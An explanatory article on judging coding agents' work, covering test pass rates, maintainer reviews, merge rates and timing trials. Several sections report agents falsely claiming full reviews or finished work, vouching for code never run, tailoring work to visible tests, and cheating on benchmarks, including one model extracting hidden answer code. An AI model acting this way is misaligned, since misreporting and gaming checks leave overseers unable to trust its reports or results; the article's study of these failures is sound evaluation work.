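The agent is equally good in every row, but its pass rate rises from 60.2% to 97.0% as the tests get weaker. In the last row, wrong changes pass as often as correct ones, so a pass provides no information about whether a change is correct, and the chance that it is stays at 60%.

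Strict tests, which reject some correct changes, have a smaller effect on the chance that a passing change is correct. If the tests accepted every correct change instead of 97%, that chance would stay at about 83%, and if they accepted only 70%, it would fall to 78%. Strictness mainly affects the chance that a failing change is correct, which is 6% when the tests reject 3% of correct changes and 39% when they reject 30%. In the second case, a team that discards every failing change throws away a lot of good work.

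The starting probability matters as well. With the original 97% and 30%, a pass raises p from 0.3 to 0.58, or from 0.9 to 0.97, so a team can't apply the 83% to work where the agent is less reliable.

The re-testing studies give a rough estimate of the share of wrong changes that real tests let through. Wang and colleagues examined three agents, which made 1,500 attempts in total. Of these, 623 failed and about 96 passed but were wrong. If every failed attempt was wrong, the tests passed about 13% of the wrong changes. Yu and colleagues' 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, with 3,959 failures and 2,184 wrong passes, which gives 36% by the same calculation. OpenAI's audit suggests that some of the failed attempts were correct, which would raise both percentages. The studies used different agents and different standards for calling a patch wrong, so the difference between their percentages doesn't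 show that the problem is growing.

For the ordinary feature in the earlier cost example, accepting a change without the 25-minute check was best only if p was above about 0.94. A pass that leaves p at 0.83 therefore doesn't justify skipping the check, but a pass from tests that let through only 5% of wrong changes does. The check may also catch fewer than its usual 70% of errors after a pass, because the tests have already removed the obvious ones.

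### What to ask about a pass rate

What a passed test suite shows depends partly on who wrote the tests. SWE-bench uses tests written by developers who had solved the same problem and knew nothing about the agent's change. These tests are independent of the agent, unlike tests the agent writes itself, but they can be specific to the developer's own solution.

An agent's pass rate is weaker evidence that its code works if the agent had access to the tests, because it may have fitted the code to those particular tests. SWE-bench hides its tests, but an agent working in a company's codebase can often run the tests and keep editing until they pass.

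The most important thing to know about a test suite is how many wrong changes it has rejected in trials. Benchmark builders often check only that the reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails, as Dan and colleagues did for all 642 tasks in the final version of V2. Tests can pass this check and still accept wrong changes. *Veritas* (2026) tried incorrect results on the official graders of several other agent benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the graders for 33 of 146 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a result that was close but wrong. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 graders accepted a corrupted output.

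A team can run the same kind of trial on its own tests, using past errors that the tests missed and deliberately faulty changes. Each wrong change that passes also reveals a missing test. Gao improved the Django flush test by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the flush command. The faulty repair then failed and the sound ones still passed.

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how many wrong changes the tests let through. If they reject 18 of 20, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If 60% of all changes are correct (p = 0.6) and 97% of correct changes pass, the chance that a passing change is correct ranges from 82% to 99% across that interval.

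## When the evidence comes from the agent itself

SWE-bench's tests come from developers who never saw the agent's change. A team with a new request rarely has such tests. Instead, it has the agent's statement that the work is finished, the tests the agent wrote, and results from checks that the agent could run any number of times.

A result that is equally common for correct and wrong changes is not evidence of correctness, as with the weakest test suite in the earlier table. If an agent calls everything finished, its saying so is not evidence that a change is correct. The same is true of passing tests when the agent keeps editing until its own tests pass. Those tests may well have improved the code, but measuring the improvement requires an independent check.

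### The claim that the work is done

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measures how well an agent's submission of a patch predicts that the code works. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks from five Python projects, with five runs per task. The submit rate is the share of all runs in which the agent submitted a patch, and the resolve rate is the share of all runs in which the submitted patch passed the benchmark's tests. Dividing the resolve rate by the submit rate gives the chance that a submitted patch passes.

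| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Submitted patches that pass | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 67% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 80% |

A team that judged agents only by how often they submitted a patch would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last. By resolve rate, Claude ranks first and Gemini ranks above GPT-5, although the confidence intervals for Gemini and GPT-5 overlap. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so knowing that it submitted one doesn't help predict whether the patch works. Knowing that Gemini submitted one raises the chance that it solved the task from 50% to 71%. Mehta credits Gemini with failing honestly, but in the case the paper describes, Gemini kept rereading the same files until it reached the step limit.

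The last column concerns what Mehta calls silent semantic failures, tasks on which all five runs submit a patch and none passes:

Silent failure rate = (5 × number of silent-failure tasks) / (number of runs that did not resolve their task)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks and 139 unsuccessful runs, for a rate of 95/139, or 68%. Because the rate is a share of failures, it can look alarming even for a model that seldom fails. Claude's 40% is 14% of its runs. The rate also leaves out many failures that a team running an agent once per task would find just as hard to see. GPT-5's other 44 unsuccessful runs also ended with a submitted patch, but on tasks it solved in at least one other run.

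Rerunning the agent and checking whether its answers agree would not expose the silent failures. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the correct fix was to remove a conversion that the library made without a warning. In all five runs, Claude added a warning but left the conversion in place. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five runs.

Mehta then tested whether agents would recognise that there was nothing to do. For ten tasks, the developer's fix was already in the code when the agent received the bug report. Depending on the model, the agent edited the correct code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs.

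Some of the apparent failures in the main experiment may be correct patches that the tests rejected. No model passed the tests for eight of the 50 tasks on any run, and OpenAI's audit of Verified found serious flaws in most of the often-failed tasks it examined. The experiment also used only one, minimal agent program, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

Newer models still overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review file sets small enough for each model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final response either claimed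 a full review or didn't mention the gap, according to the AI model that classified the responses. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Those were constructed tasks, but the problem also occurs in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions. In 37.2% of them, at least one claim went beyond or contradicted the agent's own records. In another session from the same collection, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed. After restarting the server, the user got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

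Yang and colleagues also traced cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the user's time between messages. An untrue report doesn't always mean the code is bad, since an agent can misdescribe a change that works.

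Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Four of the nine vouched for code whose final version had never been run.

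A team should score an agent's claims separately from its work. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would score about the same on work alone, since Opus 5 covered every file in 39 of 100 runs and Sol in 41. But Opus 5 disclosed that it had missed files in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, while Sol did so in only 3 of 59.

In the earlier model, an agent's admission of failure works like a check that takes no time and catches 41% of the first agent's failures and 5% of the second's. Suppose both agents write ordinary features, get each change right 80% of the time, never report a correct change as a failure, and admit their failures at those same rates. If the team discards the admitted failures and accepts everything else unchecked, each change from the first agent gains about 25 minutes on average, and each change from the second loses about 18. The admission rates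 come from file reviews, not feature work, so a team would have to measure its own agents on its own kind of work.

### Tests that the agent wrote

A pull request that includes new test files looks better checked than one without them. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined what those files contain. They used the same 33,596 pull requests as Duma and colleagues and gathered the lines that agents had added to each test file. They then used a program to search those lines for assertions, which are statements that make a test fail if a condition doesn't hold.

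The program rated a file's added lines as strong if they compared a result with an expected value, or checked for a particular error, type or content. It rated them as weak if, for instance, they checked only that a result existed. Of 86,156 sets of added lines, 80.2% were rated weak or had no assertion.

The program checked only added lines, so when an agent edited the setup of a file full of good assertions, the edit counted as having none. The result therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of agents' tests are useless. New files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The overall figure mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests. The data end in July 2025.

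The categories are also rough. The program rated a bare true-or-false assertion as weak, even though such an assertion can precisely check a function that returns true or false. It also ignored tests that detect a fault by crashing or timing out. On a sample of 384, its labels matched the researchers' 86.7% of the time.

A search for patterns can also overrate a test. The mistaken fourth test that the shop's agent might have written would count as strong:

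```python
assert delivery_fee(50) == 4
```

The method can find tests that compare nothing, but it can't tell whether a comparison is the right one.

Agents also write temporary tests as they work, and these may never reach the pull request. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied these tests on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files on 97.6%.

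Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions given to each of four models and compared the results with its original runs. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so on 466 tasks where it had previously written none. It still solved 359 of the 500 tasks, because it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. It also generated 20% more text. Gemini 3 Pro, also told to write tests, solved 5 fewer tasks than before. When told not to write test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner 9 fewer, but they took in 49% and 33% less text, respectively.

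None of the differences in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant, but the tests may still have had some value, since the interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents told not to create test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software.

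The effect may be small partly because much of this test code doesn't test anything. On tasks that it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files with about four print statements for every assertion. Printing a value helps an agent see what the code does, but a wrong value doesn't make the test fail.

The agent may also have misunderstood the task before it wrote either the code or the tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem by giving the two jobs to separate agents. The test agent sees the issue and the old code, but not the repair. Its test must fail on the old code, and the repair agent can't edit the test afterwards.

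Having a separate agent write the test did not help by itself. Without such a test, a repair agent built on a small Qwen model solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved only 57.3% with tests written by a second copy of the same model, but 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen model wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix for 22.2% of the tasks, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bad test can lead an agent away from a correct repair. After the researchers trained one Qwen agent to write tests and another to make repairs, the pair solved 72.6%.

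Checking that a new test fails on broken code takes little effort. In the shop, the old code charged £4 for delivery on every order. Only the £80 test fails on that code, so only that test is evidence that free delivery works.

The team can also find missing tests by altering the new code, as in the trials described earlier. If they change ">" to ">=" in the agent's function, all three tests still pass, which shows that none of them checks a value of exactly £50.

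A test that fails on the old code can still be wrong, because a test based on a misreading of the task can fail there too. This may be why Mehta got little benefit from telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing anything. The resolve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, although the number of silent-failure tasks fell from 19 to 16.

### Work aimed at the check

Even good tests from an outside source become weaker evidence when the agent can run them while it works. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study at Microsoft, agents had to take an interactive data table written in React and rebuild it in Angular, another framework for web interfaces. The instructions called for a library (code that other programs can reuse) and ruled out a single self-contained demo.

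The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. They had to run these on a demo application, because a table does nothing until a program displays it. GitHub's Copilot agent attempted the job 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read their code. In only one of these two conditions, the researchers told the agent that the tests were a development aid and not the goal.

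The researchers also inspected four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table. The results table shows how many runs had at least one of these parts either missing from the library or unused because the demo contained its own copy.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | Runs with a missing or unused part | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with a missing or unused part |
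|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other eleven runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the library lacked a working part that the customer had asked for. One GPT-5.5 run that passed 221 tests delivered a single 1,758-line file instead of a library, yet its final report described the separate table components as finished.

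To confirm the inspection's findings, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In a GPT-5.5 run where the resizing part was unused, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the library was properly connected, 12 of the 29 failed after the same replacement.

Access to the tests did help. Agents without access left out between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, while four Claude runs with access produced a fully connected library that passed every test. But runs that had bypassed the library also scored 222, so the score could not distinguish them from those four. The study covers one job and two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

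Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the demos behaved as required. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures something closer to cheating by altering coding tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass. In the shop, the issue could still specify free delivery at £50 while an added test requires a £4 fee. An agent could pass only by ignoring the issue or bypassing the test, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Leading models at the time cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. An agent may cheat less on tasks that have an honest solution.

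On ordinary tasks, evaluators must decide how to score the cheating they detect, and their choice can change the result enormously. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

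When METR counted the detected cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

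Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a team deciding whether to rely on an agent, because a copied answer doesn't give the team working software. This method may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Undetected cheating makes the model look more capable than it is, because all three methods count it as success.

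The main protection is to hold some tests back. The agent can use one set while it works, and after it stops, the team runs another on a clean copy of the final code. Gao applies a similar rule in experiments on code repair, where a completion counts as supported only if the named checks passed on the exact final version and again after the agent finished. Testing the final version this way would catch reports like those in *AgentSWE*, in which the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

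Held-back tests lose their value if the team keeps sending the failures back to the agent. Ma and colleagues' agents never saw the tests' code, but they still used the tests' names and results to tailor their work to raise the score. A team that wants to give such feedback needs another set of tests whose results the agent never receives.

The held-back checks should also cover what the team asked for, which may include more than the program's on-screen behavior. For the runs without test access, Ma and colleagues connected each delivered library to their own small application and tested the result. The same procedure would have exposed the missing and unused parts in the other runs, because the agent's demo could not have replaced them.

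## Asking maintainers whether they would accept the change

Held-back tests can show whether a change behaves as the team asked, but not whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or will be easy to alter later. Maintainers consider all of this when they decide whether to merge a change, so researchers also use maintainers' decisions to measure usefulness. Some run experiments in which maintainers say whether they would accept agents' changes. Others count how many of the agents' changes are merged in ordinary work. Counting is much easier, but the person who asked for a change is often the one who merges it.

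### METR's blinded review

In a study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents ran on five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

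The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. METR mixed in 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. Because the maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, METR checked whether repetition made them stricter or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

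For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and counted all the others as rejected. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests often rejected good changes. In a side check of 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%, but correcting for the observed rate barely changed the results.

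### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If g is the average test score and m is the average acceptance rate, then:

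g − m = 34.9

g − m/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives an m of about 23% and a g of about 58%.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Divided by the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human fixes. METR says that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged even after the adjustment, but the share calculated from these averages is about 42%.

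The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers' rejections of human fixes were noise that affected agents' changes equally. Some rejections may instead reflect standards that have risen since the original merge. On the other hand, maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes and been more likely to accept those as a result.

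Many of the rejected human fixes were close to acceptable. Maintainers rated about 85% of all the human fixes as at least 80% of the way there. When METR repeated the analysis with that lower bar for success, the agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed

The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for instance too long or out of line with the project's standards. METR found that the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faults in their core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures than 3.7 and more changes whose only fault was code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's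 models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

The 39% acceptance rate is not an estimate of p, the chance that a change is correct, because a change rejected for clumsy code may be entirely correct. Such a change takes someone time to tidy up, or creates extra work later if nobody does. A team estimating p therefore needs to separate these rejections from those of changes that don't fix the issue, which are wrong changes that the tests missed.

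METR also examined whether the gap between the test score and the adjusted acceptance rate was growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

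The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer. METR divided the scikit-learn changes between the two maintainers, so the study doesn't report how often two people would agree about the same change.

Finally, METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

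| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference looks much larger in minutes than in percentage points. Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success at every length greatly shortens the task length at which agents succeed half the time. The individual values are rough, because SWE-bench gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and has few very short or very long tasks. METR is confident that tests overstate the time horizon by a large amount, but it is not confident about how fast either version is growing.

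### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't satisfy the maintainers, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, because METR couldn't keep the checks working on old copies of the projects. METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them not to reject a change for lacking its own tests, which favoured the agents.

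No model in the study is newer than late 2025. According to The Decoder, co-author Joel Becker argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. His argument holds only if the qualities maintainers look for improve as fast as the ones that tests measure, and METR's trend data are too noisy to show whether they do.

The human fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) used 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

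An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's changes, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had an error in its main function.

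METR estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task. In the earlier model, r would be 26 minutes and V about 78, so repairing such a change would still save about 52 minutes, minus review time. METR calls these estimates very rough. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an agent had written everything. They estimated the repair time by comparing each change with the human developer's version, but didn't grade the human versions in the same way as a baseline. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so a small company's code might need less tidying.

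### Newer models and maintainers' criteria

Recruiting maintainers for every new model is slow. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead asked maintainers to write down in advance what would make them accept or reject a change. More than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped build 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Their criteria include blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge, and less serious points about style and readability. FrontierCode applies the criteria using tests, automatic limits on which files the agent may touch, and a language model. Any tests the agent writes must also fail on the old code, as in *ExecCritic*.

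A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the remaining points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The share of changes that a maintainer could merge is at least as high as the average score, because a change with minor faults but no blockers scores less than 100%.

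In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so no test of the program's current behaviour could have found the fault. The maintainer had made it a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of each long warning would be separated from the rest.

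Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made FrontierCode and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. The company claims 81% fewer grading errors than other benchmarks, but elsewhere says the same figure refers only to false positives. The FrontierCode leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so the June scores don't show how well the best current agents perform.

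Formal mathematics separates acceptability from correctness more cleanly. Mathlib is a library of mathematics in which a computer checks every proof when the library is built. *MathlibPR* (2026) collected 15,895 versions of proposed additions that had built successfully, and labelled 4,486 of them (28%) as not ready to merge. In 3,687 cases, it paired a version that built successfully with the later one that Mathlib's maintainers accepted. A few of the 28% may be wrong in a way the computer can't detect, because a valid proof can still rely on a badly chosen definition. But maintainers evidently ask for much more than a proof that works.

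### Merge rates in ordinary work

Projects accept far more of agents' changes outside experiments. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from 2,361 public projects between May and July 2025, excluding those still open. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida gave merge rates of 81.2% when one person handled the change and 80.3% when several did.

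One person usually handled everything. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer both reviewed the change and added code to it, and in another 9.8% a single developer reviewed it without adding any. (The paper's count for the larger group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the full sample. It left out some rare patterns, which may explain the difference.)

"Reviewed" probably has a loose meaning here. The sample comes from a collection in which Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61.4% of pull requests. Even if every pull request that Raida and Hou left out lacked a recorded review, nearly half of those they kept must have lacked one too. Raida and Hou's method counts anyone who merged or closed a pull request as a participant, so some of these reviewers may have done nothing but merge the pull request.

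A merge rate combines how often the agent is right with how often the approver accepts wrong changes. The invented cases in the table all have a merge rate of 81%.

| Changes that are correct | Correct changes merged | Wrong changes merged | Merged changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94% | 8% | 99% |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 81% | 81% | 60% |

The approver in the top row is careful and the one in the bottom row can't tell correct code from faulty code, but their merge rates are identical. Unlike METR's maintainers, a developer who asked for a change has several reasons to judge it like the approvers in the lower rows. They may share the agent's misunderstanding, because both worked from the same request. If the shop's developer had written "over £50" when the shop's policy was "£50 or more", the faulty code would have looked right to them. They want the feature,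 and they may bear only part of the loss if it fails. They can also raise the merge rate without the agent getting any better, by discarding bad attempts before anyone sees a pull request or by repairing the code before merging it.

A second reviewer may still help, even though the merge rates were similar for one person and for several. Raida told Help Net Security that people working alone mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled fixes. The data also end at the merge, so a second reviewer could have prevented errors that would only have appeared later.

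More recent counts also show many merges without a human reviewer. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests on public GitHub, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 merged changes from mid-July to mid-August 2026, and on 44.3% of 230 from early May to early June. Both figures are well above the 14% that Agarwal and colleagues found for early 2026, but the samples are small and the selection of projects differs.

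A rejection is no clearer a sign of a change's quality than a merge. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an inspection of 717 closed pull requests by agents in which 33% of the rejections had no visible reason. It also cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, from before coding agents existed, in which an author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Quality does have some influence. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents in which the unmerged ones were larger and failed automated checks more often.

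Comparisons between agents have the same weakness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, after allowing for differences between projects and over time, but not for who made the decision. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that Copilot's pull requests drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. An agent whose work gets more scrutiny may have a lower merge rate for that reason alone.

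### Running a blinded review

A team can get better evidence from a small version of METR's experiment on its own code.

1. Choose agents' changes at random, in the form the agent submitted them, before anyone edited them. Choose human changes of similar size and type, also as first submitted. METR's human fixes had already been through review, which made them a demanding comparison.
2. Remove names, labels and leftover files that reveal the author, and rewrite the descriptions in one format. Run the same automated checks on every change and show the reviewers the results.
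3. Give the changes, in mixed order, to reviewers who neither requested nor wrote them. Ask the reviewers to guess whether a person or an agent wrote each one. If they usually guess correctly, the blinding has failed.
4. Record the decision, the main reason for any rejection, the time spent on the review and the estimated time to repair the change. Keep faulty behaviour separate from poor style.
5. Have two people review the same changes independently, and measure how often they agree.

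Simple agreement can mislead, because two people who accept most changes will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 of the same 50 changes. They both accept 25 and both reject 15, so they agree on 40, or 80%. By chance, they would both accept 0.6 × 0.6 of the changes and both reject 0.4 × 0.4, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If kappa is close to 0, the decisions depend mostly on who did the review, and the team should agree on its criteria before using the results.

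The team should report the acceptance rates for agents' and human changes together, with their margins of error. With 50 changes of each sort, rates of 40% and 68% differ by 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 47 points. To estimate p, the team should use the share of agents' changes that reviewers rejected for faulty behaviour, not the share rejected for any reason. If that share is 20%, p is probably somewhat below 80%, because reviewers also miss errors.

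## Timing the work with and without the agent

A blinded review helps a team estimate p, the chance that a change is correct. For the cost model, the team also needs to estimate V, the time a correct change saves, which depends on how long the work would have taken without the agent. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference an agent makes to the time, quantity or value of work.

Timing the same task with and without the agent doesn't give a fair comparison, because a developer who does a task twice is quicker the second time. Comparing different tasks can also mislead, because developers choose which ones to give the agent. If they keep the hard tasks for themselves, the agent will look fast even if it saves no time. In a randomised comparison, a developer lists some tasks, and a coin flip decides whether they may use the agent on each one. With enough tasks, the two groups are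 about equally hard on average, so a difference in time that is too large to be chance comes from the agent.

The developer has to define the tasks before the coin flip that decides whether the agent is allowed. People with an agent may write longer code or split their work into more pull requests, so counting lines of code or pull requests afterwards can show an increase even when they have done no more work.

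### What goes on the clock

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing the prompt, the agent works for 20 minutes, and the developer reviews the result for 15. If one change in five fails the review and the developer then does that task by hand, this adds an average of 12 minutes per task.

| What the clock counts | Minutes | Speed compared with 60 minutes by hand |
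|---|---|---|
| The agent's work only | 20 | 3× |
| Prompting and waiting | 30 | 2× |
| Prompting, waiting and review (elapsed time) | 45 | 1.33× |
| Prompting and review (attended time) | 25 | 2.4× |
| Elapsed time with repair | 57 | 1.05× |
| Attended time with repair | 37 | 1.62× |

Elapsed time is the right measure if a customer is waiting for the feature, or if the developer does nothing useful while the agent works. Attended time is right if the developer spends the whole wait on other work. Most developers are probably somewhere in between, because switching between tasks takes some effort.

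Running several agents at once makes the work harder to time. If the developer prompts a second agent while the first is working, two such tasks take 60 minutes from start to finish, compared with 120 by hand, which is twice as fast. But the first task is open for 45 minutes and the second for 50, so someone who timed each task separately and added the results would get 95 minutes and calculate a speedup of only 1.26 times.

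Trials often report the change in time instead of the speed. A change of −25% means that tasks take three-quarters as long with the agent, which is 1.33 times as fast, while a change of +25% is 0.8 times as fast.

### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest because much better models have replaced the ones it tested. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

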